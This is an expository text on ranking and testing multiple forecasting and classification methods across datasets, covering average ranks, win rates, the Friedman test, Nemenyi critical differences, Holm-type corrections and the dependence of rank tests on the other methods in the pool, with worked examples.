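DPE and Hybrid-LSTM tie for the first two places in South Australia, so each gets a rank of 1.5. XGBoost has by far the highest mean error, but the Transformer has the worst average rank because it usually comes third or fourth.

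### Win rates and Elo scores

An average rank is a win rate on a different scale. Suppose a method has rank r on a dataset, with L methods below it in error and E methods equal to it. Then r = 1 + L + E/2. It beats the remaining k − 1 − L − E methods, and with ties counting half, its wins come to k − 1 − L − E/2, which equals k − r. Dividing by its k − 1 opponents and averaging over the datasets gives its win rate against the rest of the pool:

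W = (k − R)/(k − 1).

XGBoost's average rank of 2.75 among four methods therefore means a win rate of 1.25/3, or 42%. Counting the wins gives the same answer. XGBoost beats DPE on two datasets, Hybrid-LSTM on three and the Transformer on five, for a total of 10 wins in 24 comparisons.

The formula also shows why average ranks from different studies are hard to compare. A gap of one place equals 33 percentage points of win rate among four methods, 10 among eleven, and less than one among 128. GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard sorted by average rank, displayed 128 entries when Sikder and Pillutla (2026) analysed it in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*. Shchur and colleagues report win rates because the meaning of a rank gap depends on the number of methods, and because a win rate can describe a single pair of methods.

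Some benchmarks report Elo scores, which come from chess. The Bradley–Terry model behind them gives each method a strength θ and sets the probability that method i beats method j at 1/(1 + e^(−λ(θᵢ − θⱼ))), where λ is usually chosen so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Shchur and colleagues prove that Elo scores and win rates put the methods in the same order when every method runs on every dataset. The best-fitting strengths make each method's expected wins equal its actual wins. A stronger method has better odds against every opponent, so it must also have more wins. If some methods are not run on every dataset, the methods no longer all face the same opponents equally often, and the two orders can differ.

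*LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark of pretrained forecasting models, reports average rank, win rate and Elo side by side, all computed from the same errors. With complete results, the three columns must give the same order, so their agreement doesn't make that order any more certain.

### What ranking within a dataset achieves

Unlike the signed-rank test, average ranks don't require errors from different datasets to be on a common scale. Changing the units of a dataset multiplies every error in its row by the same number, which leaves the ranks in that row unchanged. Squaring the errors, taking their logarithms or dividing them by the error of a baseline doesn't change the ranks either.

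Changing the error measure can still change the ranks, because the new measure may order the methods differently within a dataset. Among all eleven methods in Bhambu and Dey's study, XGBoost's average rank is 5.94 on RMSE and 5.13 on MAPE.

Ranking also limits the effect of one very bad result. A single dataset can lower a method by at most k − 1 places, which changes its average rank by at most (k − 1)/n, or 1.25 places for eleven methods on eight datasets. XGBoost comes last in Queensland with an RMSE of 0.0669, and it would still come last with an RMSE of 6. This limit also gives some protection against faulty data. If 0.0669 were a misprint for 0.0069, correcting it would cut XGBoost's mean error by a third but improve its average rank among the eleven by only an eighth of a place.

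Sikder and Pillutla measured this effect on GIFT-Eval, whose results come from 28 datasets. For each of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries, they calculated the share of the variance in the estimated difference that came from the most influential dataset. The median share was 61% for geometric means of scaled errors, and it reached 93% for one pair. For average ranks, the median was 31%. One dataset can still matter a great deal with average ranks, but it dominates far fewer comparisons.

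### Narrow wins and large failures

An average rank does not measure the size of wins and losses. In this constructed example, three methods run on ten datasets, with errors in comparable units.

| | Error on nine datasets | Error on the tenth | Average rank | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 10.00 | 1.2 | 1.88 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.9 | 1.20 |

Method A is 2% better than B on nine datasets and ten times worse on the tenth. It has the best average rank and the worst mean error. Its average rank would still be 1.2 if its error on the tenth dataset were 1,000. If A failed this badly on three datasets, it would still rank first, with an average rank of 1.6 against 1.7 for B.

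Real results show a milder version of this conflict. Shchur and colleagues compared 21 models on *fev-bench*, including AutoETS, which automatically chooses an exponential smoothing model, and LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost. On a measure of how well the models forecast a range of possible outcomes, AutoETS has a win rate of 33.0% and LightGBM 31.8%, equivalent to average ranks of 14.4 and 14.6. But the geometric mean of AutoETS's errors is 27% higher than that of the seasonal naive forecast, while LightGBM's is 21% lower. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), a study of marketplace demand, also reports a better mean rank but a worse pooled error for two methods, including LightGBM.

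A method can also have a poor average rank despite a low average error. This can happen when many methods have similar errors, because a slightly larger error then moves a method down many places. One GIFT-Eval entry is 43rd by average rank but 7th by geometric mean error. In Bhambu and Dey's results for the Dow Jones, a method with an error of 0.0086 has rank 2.5 and one with an error of 0.0089 has rank 6, so a 3% larger error lowers the rank by 3.5 places. For Queensland, the methods in ninth and tenth place have errors of 0.0045 and 0.0415, so an error nine times as large lowers the rank by only one place.

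An average rank also hides variation between datasets. XGBoost's average rank of 5.94 is almost exactly sixth, the middle of eleven places, but it doesn't rank sixth on any dataset. It ranks first on Bitcoin and the Dow Jones, and between eighth and eleventh on four of the five electricity datasets. Someone choosing a method for share prices would learn much more from the individual ranks than from their average.

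### When to prefer the average rank

Whether A deserves first place in the constructed example depends on how much harm a failed forecast does. Average rank suits a study that asks which method is most likely to beat a randomly chosen rival on a new problem, when errors can't be meaningfully compared across datasets. Demšar defends ranks by arguing that researchers generally prefer methods that do well on as many problems as possible. Ranking A first is also reasonable if users can recognise a failed forecast before acting on it and switch to a simpler method.

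Choosing A would be a mistake for anyone whose losses grow with every unit of error and who cannot spot a bad forecast in advance. Large gains can matter as much as large losses. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) describe a method with a 90% chance of doing trivially worse than its rival and a 10% chance of doing much better. They expect many people to choose that method, although average rank strongly favours its rival.

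Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, call this insensitivity to the size of score differences "magnitude-blindness" and propose weighting the ranks. When higher scores are better, they multiply each method's rank on a dataset by (best − worst)/(own − worst), where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest scores on that dataset and "own" is the method's score. The worst method gets a separate penalty because its denominator would be zero.

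In one of their examples, method A has an accuracy of 0.81 against B's 0.80 on 30 datasets, but 0.10 against 0.95 on the other ten. A third method scores 0.20 on the 30 datasets and 0.08 on the ten. The ordinary average ranks are 1.25 for A and 1.75 for B, and the weighted ranks are 22.5 and about 1.8. The weighting puts B, the more reliable method, first, but it also removes the upper limit on ranks, which restricted how much extreme datasets could affect the average. A's weighted rank also depends on the third method, and would have been 9.75 if that method had scored 0.05 instead of 0.08 on the ten datasets. A simpler remedy is to keep the ordinary ranks and report them with a measure of how large the differences are, such as the skill score.

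### Checking a published table

The ranks of k methods on each dataset add up to 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2. Sharing ranks between tied methods doesn't change this total, so the average ranks must have the same sum. The four averages in the first table add up to 10, as they should for k = 4. So do the averages in Demšar's comparison of four versions of C4.5, where 3.143 + 2.000 + 2.893 + 1.964 = 10.

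Eleven methods should give 66. These are the average ranks that Bhambu and Dey published for RMSE:

| Method | Published average rank |
|---|---|
| DPE | 2.94 |
| PaDPE | 3.00 |
| Hybrid-LSTM | 5.56 |
| LSTM | 5.94 |
| XGBoost | 6.50 |
| GRU | 6.63 |
| AdaBoost | 7.13 |
| Transformer | 7.31 |
| Highway-LSTM | 8.25 |
| COBRA | 8.50 |
| k-NN | 9.94 |
| Sum | 71.70 |

The sum is 5.7 too high. Rounding eleven figures to two decimals could account for at most 0.06 of that. Giving tied methods the worst of their shared places, instead of the average, would add only about 1.6. The published MAPE ranks sum to 71.15, a similar excess.

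Recalculating the average ranks from the printed RMSE table gives 2.69 for DPE, 2.75 for PaDPE (a variant of DPE that the study also proposes) and 5.94 for XGBoost. Every published rank is higher than the recalculated one by less than a full place. A twelfth method that was ranked but left out of the table would produce this pattern, because it would push each method down one place on every dataset where it had the lower error. The average ranks of twelve methods must add up to 78, so the missing method's would be about 6.3. But Bhambu and Dey don't mention a twelfth method, and the published ranks could instead come from an earlier version of the errors. DPE and PaDPE lead by a wide margin in both the published and recalculated ranks.

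Ranks can pass the check and still be wrong. Ranking the methods in the wrong direction, from highest error to lowest, gives the same sum. So does giving tied methods consecutive ranks instead of their average. On one dataset in Demšar's table, two versions of C4.5 both score 0.975 but have ranks 2 and 3, perhaps because their unrounded scores differed. The check works best for finding omitted methods, missing results and inconsistent treatment of ties.

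### Average ranks and p-values in the same table

An average rank describes the results and has no p-value of its own. Demšar considers average ranks a fair comparison by themselves, and uses a separate test to decide whether they differ by more than chance. Average ranks vary by chance even among equally good methods. If k = 11 methods were interchangeable, each one's rank on a dataset would be equally likely to be any number from 1 to 11. Its average over n = 8 independent datasets would have a standard deviation of √[(k² − 1)/(12n)], or about 1.1 places.

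Bhambu and Dey print a p-value beside each average rank, but they calculate the two separately. Each p-value comes from a signed-rank test that compares DPE with one other method, using only the errors of those two. The average ranks depend on all the methods in the pool.

The two columns can therefore order methods differently. COBRA, the older ensemble method that DPE extends, has an average rank of 8.50 and a p-value of 0.01. The Transformer's average rank is closer to DPE's, at 7.31, but its p-value is smaller, at 0.007, because DPE beat it on all eight datasets but had a slightly higher error than COBRA in Victoria. COBRA's average rank is worse than the Transformer's because it lost more often to the other methods, and those losses don't affect its signed-rank test against DPE.

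## How are more than two methods tested together?

Comparing every pair of eleven methods would take 55 signed-rank tests, and some would probably give small p-values by chance. Demšar recommends first using a single test to check whether the average ranks differ at all, then using a stricter comparison of individual methods to find which ones differ.

### False positives in many tests

A set of k methods forms k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so seven methods form 21. If no two methods differ, each test at the 0.05 threshold has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. If the 21 tests were independent, the chance of avoiding a false positive in all of them would be 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34, which leaves a 66% chance of at least one. The probability of at least one false positive in the whole set, or family, of tests is called the family-wise error rate.

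The 21 tests are not independent, because each method appears in six of them. For tests that compare the average ranks of seven interchangeable methods over many datasets, the family-wise error rate is about 44%, lower than the 66% for independent tests but still far above 5%.

Demšar criticises papers that run all 21 tests and then list the significant pairs. The number of tests can be much larger. *Predicting Default Probabilities for Stress Tests* (2022) counts 462 pairwise comparisons in each round of its validation and 22,638 in total. If none of its models differed, about 1,100 of those comparisons would still be significant at the 0.05 threshold.

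The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 21 tests each p-value must be below 0.0024. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of each test's chance, so it is at most 5% whether or not the tests are independent. However, such a strict threshold misses many real differences.

### The Friedman test

The Friedman test combines the average ranks of all k methods into one statistic. If the methods were interchangeable, each would have an expected average rank of (k + 1)/2. The statistic adds up the squared distances from that value:

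χ²F = [12n / (k(k + 1))] × Σ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

Here Rⱼ is the average rank of method j over n datasets. For large n, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis, for these reasons:

1. If the methods are interchangeable, every order of the k methods is equally likely on each dataset. A method's rank then has variance (k² − 1)/12.
2. The ranks on a dataset have a fixed sum, so a high rank for one method means lower ranks for the others. Any two ranks therefore have a covariance of −(k + 1)/12.
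3. Averaging over n independent datasets divides the variance and the covariance by n. When n is large, it also makes the distribution of the average ranks close to normal.
4. Now take k independent normal variables, each with variance k(k + 1)/(12n), and subtract their mean from each. The results have exactly the variances and covariances of the average ranks. The sum of their squares, divided by k(k + 1)/(12n), has a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. One degree is lost because the deviations must add up to zero.

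Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets. One has fixed settings, and the other three tune the settings m, cf, or both.

| Version of C4.5 | Average rank | Distance from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 3.143 | +0.643 |
| m tuned | 2.000 | −0.500 |
| cf tuned | 2.893 | +0.393 |
| Both tuned | 1.964 | −0.536 |

The squared distances add up to 1.105. Multiplying by 12 × 14/(4 × 5) = 8.4 gives χ²F = 9.28. With three degrees of freedom the critical value is 7.81, so the test rejects the null hypothesis, with a p-value of about 0.026.

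Statistical software often gives a different figure for the same data because it corrects for ties. Four of the 14 datasets contain ties, which reduce the variance of the ranks, so the correction raises the statistic to 10.23.

Demšar's rule of thumb is that the chi-squared approximation needs more than 10 datasets and more than 5 methods. Smaller studies can use tables of exact critical values. Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that the approximation is too conservative, meaning that it rejects too rarely, and proposed a corrected statistic:

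F = (n − 1)χ²F / (n(k − 1) − χ²F)

χ²F reaches its maximum, n(k − 1), when the methods rank in the same order on every dataset. F therefore grows as the rankings become more similar across datasets. Its critical values come from the F distribution, using k − 1 degrees of freedom for the numerator and (k − 1)(n − 1) for the denominator. In the example, F = 13 × 9.28/(42 − 9.28) = 3.69. The critical value is 2.85, so the corrected test also rejects the null hypothesis, with a p-value of about 0.02.

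With only two methods, χ²F is the square of the z-score in the large-sample sign test, so the Friedman test extends the sign test, not the signed-rank test. The usual alternative is repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares mean errors and assumes normal distributions and similar variances. Friedman applied both tests to 56 problems in 1940. According to the figures Demšar reproduces, the two tests gave the same result at the 0.05 threshold on 50 problems. Of the other six, four were significant only by Friedman's test and two only by ANOVA.

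### The critical difference

A significant Friedman test shows only that some of the methods differ. The Nemenyi test compares every pair. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

CD = q √(k(k + 1)/(6n)).

The square root is the standard error of the gap between two average ranks. The multiplier q comes from the Studentized range, the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest of k normal variables. At least one pair of methods differs by more than CD exactly when the widest gap does, and if the methods are interchangeable, this happens 5% of the time.

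For four methods q is 2.569, so the critical difference in Demšar's example is 2.569 × √(20/84) = 1.25. The largest gap in average rank is 1.18, between the version with fixed settings and the version with both settings tuned. The Nemenyi test therefore finds no difference between any two versions, even though the Friedman test showed that the four are not all equivalent.

Demšar attributes such conflicts to the lower power of the follow-up test and says they occurred in only a few of a thousand cases in his experiments. Here, the average rank is about 2 for the two versions that tune m and about 3 for the two that don't. This difference between the two halves of the group accounts for 9.0 of the 9.28 in the Friedman statistic. The Nemenyi test does not detect it because it compares single pairs, and no two versions have average ranks that differ enough to be significant.

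*Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) also objects that the Nemenyi test's results depend on which other methods are included in the comparison.

### Comparing every method with one control

Many studies don't need to compare every pair of methods. If the question is whether tuning improves on C4.5 with fixed settings, the fixed version is the control, and only k − 1 = 3 comparisons are needed. The Bonferroni–Dunn test uses the same formula for the critical difference but divides the significance threshold by k − 1, which gives a smaller multiplier.

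| Methods | Pairs | q for all pairs (Nemenyi) | Comparisons with a control | q for a control (Bonferroni–Dunn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.343 | 2 | 2.241 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.569 | 3 | 2.394 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.728 | 4 | 2.498 |
| 7 | 21 | 2.949 | 6 | 2.638 |
| 10 | 45 | 3.164 | 9 | 2.773 |

For the four versions of C4.5, the critical difference falls from 1.25 to about 1.17. The version with both settings tuned is 1.18 places ahead of the control, which is just enough to be significant, while the version with only m tuned falls slightly short at 1.14 places.

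The Holm correction controls the same family-wise error rate but can detect more differences. For m comparisons and a threshold of α, usually 0.05, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger, stop and declare no differences.
3. Otherwise declare that difference significant, and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
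4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. That comparison and all the remaining ones are not significant.

Demšar converts each difference in average rank to a p-value by dividing it by the standard error, which is 0.488 here, and looking up the result in the normal distribution.

| Compared with fixed settings | Gap in average rank | z | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
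| Both tuned | 1.179 | 2.416 | 0.016 | 0.017 | Yes |
| m tuned | 1.143 | 2.342 | 0.019 | 0.025 | Yes |
| cf tuned | 0.250 | 0.512 | 0.607 | 0.050 | No |

The thresholds can loosen at each step while the chance of any false positive stays at or below α. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Before its first false positive, the procedure can have rejected at most the m − m₀ false hypotheses, so the threshold at that point is at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true hypotheses to have a p-value below α/m₀, and the chance of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. This argument doesn't require independent tests. The Holm correction finds every difference that Bonferroni–Dunn finds and sometimes more, so the main advantage of Bonferroni–Dunn is that a single critical difference is easy to draw.

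The Holm correction also works with p-values from other tests. In *Time Series Forecasting based on Solana Digital Asset Dataset*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) plan to follow the Friedman test with signed-rank tests instead of the Nemenyi test, and to adjust them for the number of pairs.

The correction would change the conclusions from Bhambu and Dey's results. They compare DPE with ten other methods, so the first Holm threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005. This is below 0.0078, the smallest p-value possible in their two-sided signed-rank tests on eight datasets. None of the ten comparisons could therefore be significant after the correction, even if DPE beat every other method on every dataset.

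### Why the same data give two answers

The Nemenyi test finds no differences among the four versions of C4.5, while the Holm procedure finds two, mainly because Holm corrects for three comparisons here and Nemenyi for six. The gap between the version with fixed settings and the one with both settings tuned is 2.42 standard errors in either analysis, which is significant with three comparisons but not with six. If the Holm correction covered all six pairs, its first threshold would be 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and the smallest p-value, 0.016, would be too large to meet it.

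The two results are consistent, because a non-significant Nemenyi test is not evidence that the versions perform equally well. The comparison with a control is more sensitive because it leaves out the other comparisons, such as the one between tuning m and tuning cf.

This only works if the researcher chooses the control before seeing the results. If the researcher instead picks the method with the best average rank, the largest gap between the control and another method is also the largest gap among all pairs. With interchangeable methods and many datasets, the Bonferroni–Dunn threshold would then produce at least one false positive about 8% of the time for four methods and 15% for ten, instead of 5%. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* has this weakness because it tests each forecasting model against the winner of its group and applies the Holm correction only to those comparisons.

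*An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) also warns that repeating the analysis with a different control method each time can push the family-wise error rate above its intended level. A paper that proposes a new method has an obvious control, but a review of existing methods usually doesn't, so it should correct for comparisons between all pairs.

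Studies also add tests by repeating the whole analysis. For instance, *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) runs separate rank tests for three types of forecasting model, and again for individual horizons. Each test controls the error rate for its own comparisons, but the chance of a false positive somewhere in the study is higher than in any single test.

### Reading a critical difference diagram

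Demšar introduced the critical difference diagram to show the results of these tests. It places the methods along a line by average rank, and thick bars join groups of methods whose ranks are within one critical difference of each other. His diagrams put the best ranks on the right, so it helps to check the direction of the axis. When methods are compared with a single control, the diagram marks an interval extending one critical difference to each side of the control, and methods outside it differ significantly from the control.

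At a looser threshold of 0.10, the critical difference for the C4.5 example is 1.12, and the diagram has two overlapping bars. A dot in the table below means the bar covers that version.

| Version of C4.5 | Average rank | One bar | Other bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tuned | 1.964 | ● | |
| m tuned | 2.000 | ● | |
| cf tuned | 2.893 | ● | ● |
| Fixed settings | 3.143 | | ● |

No bar joins the version with fixed settings to either version that tunes m, so it differs significantly from both. The version that tunes cf is under both bars, which means the data are insufficient to tell which group it belongs to. Demšar calls it "statistical nonsense" to conclude that it belongs to both.

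A bar therefore means only that the study did not detect a difference, and the methods may still differ. At the 0.05 threshold, one bar would cover all four versions, although the Friedman test rejects the hypothesis that they are equivalent. The gap between fixed settings and both tuned is 1.18 places, with a margin of error of about 1.25. The data are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of more than two places out of a possible three.

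Treating the bars as separate classes can also hide clear differences. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) compares eight strategies for forecasting several steps ahead on 111 series of cash withdrawals. The Iman–Davenport test is significant for all 12 tested combinations of data preparation and model selection, and the study then sorts the strategies into groups using a correction for all pairs.

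In one of these combinations, seven strategies with average ranks from 3.07 to 5.19 form a single group, and only the eighth, with an average rank of 8.00, is separate. But the Nemenyi critical difference for eight methods on 111 series is about 1.0, so the best and worst members of the group are more than two critical differences apart. The procedure seems to start a new group only where two neighbours in the ranking differ significantly, so methods with very different ranks can share a group if the gaps between neighbours are small. A diagram would have shown several overlapping bars instead.

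### Multiple comparisons with the best

Forecasting competitions often use a procedure called multiple comparisons with the best (MCB). In *The M3 Competition*, Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) say they brought it to forecasting to check conclusions that the M3 competition had drawn without formal tests. They confirmed that some methods were significantly more accurate than others, but found that the competition had not proved its claim that a combination of methods beats the individual methods in it.

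Jason Hsu developed the original version of MCB in the 1980s. It compares each candidate with the best of the others. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025) explains that it produces a set of candidates that the data cannot distinguish from the true best. Forecasting studies usually use a version based on average ranks. According to *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026), this version uses the critical distance from the Nemenyi test and treats a method as significantly worse than the best if their intervals do not overlap.

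Each interval extends half a critical difference on either side of a method's average rank, so two intervals overlap unless the methods' average ranks differ by more than one critical difference. This is why Hewamalage and colleagues call MCB practically equivalent to the Nemenyi test. It is valid to choose the best method after seeing the results because the critical difference already allows for comparisons between every pair of methods.

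In the M5 competition of 2020, teams forecast Walmart sales. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) applies MCB to the 50 leading teams and a benchmark based on exponential smoothing, using 42,840 series. With so many series, the critical difference in average rank among the 51 methods is only about 0.4. This calculation assumes that the series are independent, although many are sums of others.

The competition's winner had the lowest weighted error but was 13th by average rank, significantly behind the leader on that measure. The runner-up's weighted error was 21% lower than the benchmark's, but the runner-up was 48th by average rank and the benchmark was 42nd.

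The two measures give very different weights to the same series. Sales of individual products, either in total or by state or store, make up 99.6% of the series, so they almost completely determine the average rank. The weighted error gives these three levels of detail only a quarter of the total weight, and within each level it favours products with high sales revenue. *M5 accuracy competition* concludes that the winning teams concentrated on expensive, fast-selling products. MCB can show that the differences in average rank are unlikely to be due to chance, but Walmart might still prefer the runner-up's forecasts to the benchmark's.

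### More powerful tests for all pairs

García and Herrera advise against the Nemenyi test because it misses too many differences. Their version of the test divides the significance threshold by the number of pairs of methods, which is slightly stricter than using the Studentized range. With five methods, two average ranks must differ by 2.81 standard errors instead of 2.73.

The Holm correction improves on this by loosening the threshold after each rejection. Juliet Shaffer's 1986 procedure loosens it further by using logical links between pairs. If methods A and B differ, a third method C cannot be equal to both. Five methods form ten pairs, but once one pair differs, at most six of the others can be equal, which happens when four methods are equal and the fifth is different. Shaffer's second threshold is therefore 0.05/6, whereas Holm's is 0.05/9.

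The Bergmann–Hommel procedure checks every way of dividing the methods into groups whose members are assumed to perform equally. It rules out a division if any pair within its groups has a p-value at or below α divided by the total number of pairs within groups. Two methods differ significantly if no remaining division puts them in the same group. There are 51 divisions to check for five methods and 21,146 for nine, so the calculation quickly becomes slow as methods are added.

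García and Herrera apply all four procedures to five classifiers on 30 datasets. They report adjusted p-values, which already include the correction and can be compared directly with 0.05. Four of the ten pairs are significant under every procedure and two under none. The table gives the adjusted p-values for the other four pairs, and for C4.5 and 1-NN, which only just passes the Nemenyi test:

| Pair | Nemenyi | Holm | Shaffer | Bergmann–Hommel |
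|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 and 1-NN | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 1-NN and Kernel | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 1-NN and naive Bayes | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| C4.5 and CN2 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Naive Bayes and CN2 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.038 |

The Nemenyi test finds four significant pairs, Holm five, Shaffer six and Bergmann–Hommel eight. Several of these results depend on very small differences, such as 0.048 against 0.051.

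They may also depend on one doubtful result. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the published table gives 1-NN, which classifies each case by its nearest known example, an accuracy of 0.098, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The table lists its rank as 1, but the published average rank is calculated as if it were last. If the true accuracy was close to the Kernel method's 0.986, all four procedures would find the same four significant pairs, the ones involving Kernel.

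In a simulation, García and Herrera repeatedly drew ten datasets from a collection of fifty and applied all four procedures. Bergmann–Hommel found the most differences, followed by Shaffer, and the Nemenyi test was clearly the most conservative. García and Herrera consider Holm adequate when there are many datasets relative to the number of methods, but they strongly encourage using Shaffer's procedure because it is only slightly harder to apply. They recommend Bergmann–Hommel when the differences between methods are small enough to justify the extra computation.

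## Can adding other methods change the verdict on two of them?

Adding other methods can change the verdict on two of them if the test uses average ranks. A method's rank on a dataset depends on how many methods did better, so the gap between the average ranks of A and B also depends on the other methods. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, therefore argue that researchers should stop using the Nemenyi test and similar tests to compare pairs of methods. They note that statisticians had pointed out the problem since the 1960s, but most of the literature ignored it.

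### A significant difference from an even split

Their first example has five methods and 20 datasets. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent, so higher is better.

| Method | Datasets 1–10 | Rank | Datasets 11–20 | Rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 80 | 3 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 50 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 4 | 45 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 3 | 85 | 2 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 2 | 90 | 1 | 1.5 |

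A and B each beat the other by 30 points on ten datasets. The sign test, the signed-rank test and the t-test all give a p-value of 1, so they provide no evidence that A and B differ. When Benavoli and colleagues rank all five methods, giving the best method the highest rank, A averages 2 and B averages 3.5. The threshold for a significant gap is 1.40 with their Bonferroni correction and 1.36 with the Nemenyi test, so B is significantly better than A by either threshold.

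Splitting the gap into parts shows where it comes from. A method's average rank is 1 plus the share of datasets on which each other method beats it, so

R_A − R_B = (share where B beats A − share where A beats B) + Σ (share where X beats A − share where X beats B),

where the sum runs over every other method X. If X is better than both A and B on a dataset, or worse than both, it adds nothing. It changes the gap only when it falls between them.

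In the example, C, D and E all rank between A and B on the first ten datasets, where B beats A, but never on the last ten, where A beats B. Each of them therefore adds half a place to B's lead in average rank. A and B beat each other equally often, so the whole gap of 1.5 comes from the other three methods.

### Weaker variants of a new method

A researcher can produce this effect unintentionally. Suppose a study compares a new method with an established one on 20 datasets and includes three weaker variants of the new method, such as versions with one component removed. The new and established methods each win on 10 datasets, and the variants always rank directly behind the new method.

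The new method comes second whenever the established method wins. When the new method wins, its variants take the next three places and the established method comes fifth. The average ranks are 1.5 for the new method and 3.0 for the established one. The gap is again 1.5, so the new method is significantly better by the Nemenyi test, even though each method beats the other on half the datasets. With two variants the gap would be 1.00, just below the critical difference of 1.05.

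Real variants don't always rank directly below the original, so the effect is usually smaller. But it favours the new method whenever the variants are more similar to that method than to the established one.

### Real differences that disappear

Adding other methods can also hide a difference between two methods. In the second example, A's performance has a mean of 0 and B's has a mean of 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Higher is better, so B wins on about 86% of datasets. The pool also contains C, D and E, with means of 5, 6 and 7. With 20 datasets and no correction for multiple comparisons, the sign test detects the difference between A and B 94% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the average-rank test.

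C, D and E almost always beat both A and B, so adding them doesn't change the gap between A's and B's average ranks, which is at most one place. But the average-rank test compares this gap with the variation expected if all five methods were interchangeable, which has a variance of 5/n instead of 1/n. To differ significantly from A, B must win 15 of the 20 datasets under the sign test, but all 20 under the average-rank test. With the Nemenyi correction for all pairs, even 20 wins would not be enough, because the critical difference of 1.36 exceeds the largest possible gap.

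The same happens if the additional methods are much worse than A and B. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that adding poor methods can widen the critical difference until middling methods no longer differ significantly from the best.

### Seven classifiers on 54 datasets

The third example uses real accuracies for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. Hidden naive Bayes, an extension of the naive Bayes classifier, beats the original on 37 datasets, loses on 16 and ties on one. The table shows the result of the average-rank test for this pair in two pools of four classifiers. J48 is a decision tree, J48 graft is a variant of it, and AODE is another extension of naive Bayes.

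| Other two methods | Hidden naive Bayes | Naive Bayes | Gap | Threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48 and AODE | 2.32 | 3.08 | 0.76 | 0.66 | Yes |
| J48 and J48 graft | 2.29 | 2.90 | 0.61 | 0.66 | No |

The direct comparison contributes 0.39 to both gaps, and J48 contributes 0.11. AODE adds another 0.26 because it often falls between the two naive Bayes methods, whereas J48 graft adds only 0.11.

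The difference in average rank between the two methods is significant in seven of the ten possible pools of four methods, nine of the ten pools of five, and three of the five pools of six. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.0002 in every pool, which is below even the strictest threshold for all seven methods, 0.05/21 = 0.0024.

Such reversals were not typical, however. Of the 21 pairs among the seven classifiers, only four had a result that depended on the pool.

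### False positives

The threshold for the average-rank test rests on the assumption that every order of the methods is equally likely on each dataset. Benavoli and colleagues point out that researchers run the pairwise tests only after the Friedman test has rejected this assumption. They add that the average-rank test may then produce too many false positives among methods that are equivalent.

For example, suppose methods A and B are equally likely to beat each other on any dataset, and a third method, C, always ranks between them. A and B are then always two places apart, so the difference between their average ranks varies more than the formula assumes. With many datasets, the Nemenyi test would declare A and B different about 10% of the time instead of at most 5%. Requiring a significant Friedman test first would only reduce this to about 8%.

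### Testing each pair directly

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of methods with a test that uses only those two methods' results, then correcting for the number of pairs, for example with the Holm correction. They generally prefer the signed-rank test because it has more power, but they prefer the sign test when the differences may not be symmetric.

In *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence* (2025), Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker compared the Nemenyi test with Holm-corrected signed-rank tests by simulating five or ten methods on 20 or 40 test cases. When all methods were equally good, both approaches produced at least one false positive in about 3–5% of simulations. When the methods differed, both were about equally likely to find at least one difference, but the signed-rank tests found more of the pairwise differences. The simulated differences were symmetric,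 as the signed-rank test assumes, so its advantage may be smaller on real errors.

In simulations with five methods and 20 datasets, the Nemenyi test never separated all the methods from one another, however large the differences between them. If the methods finish in the same order on every dataset, the average ranks of neighbouring methods differ by exactly one. The critical difference falls below one only with at least 38 datasets for five methods, or 184 for ten.

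### What the replacement does not solve

The p-value of a signed-rank test between two methods doesn't depend on the other methods in the comparison, but the Holm threshold does. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compare five time series classifiers on 108 datasets. The p-value for MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime is 0.0149. Six of the ten pairs have smaller p-values and are significant, which leaves four pairs and a threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the difference between these two is not significant. With only these two and ROCKET in the study, the threshold would have been 0.05/2 = 0.025, and the same difference would have been significant.

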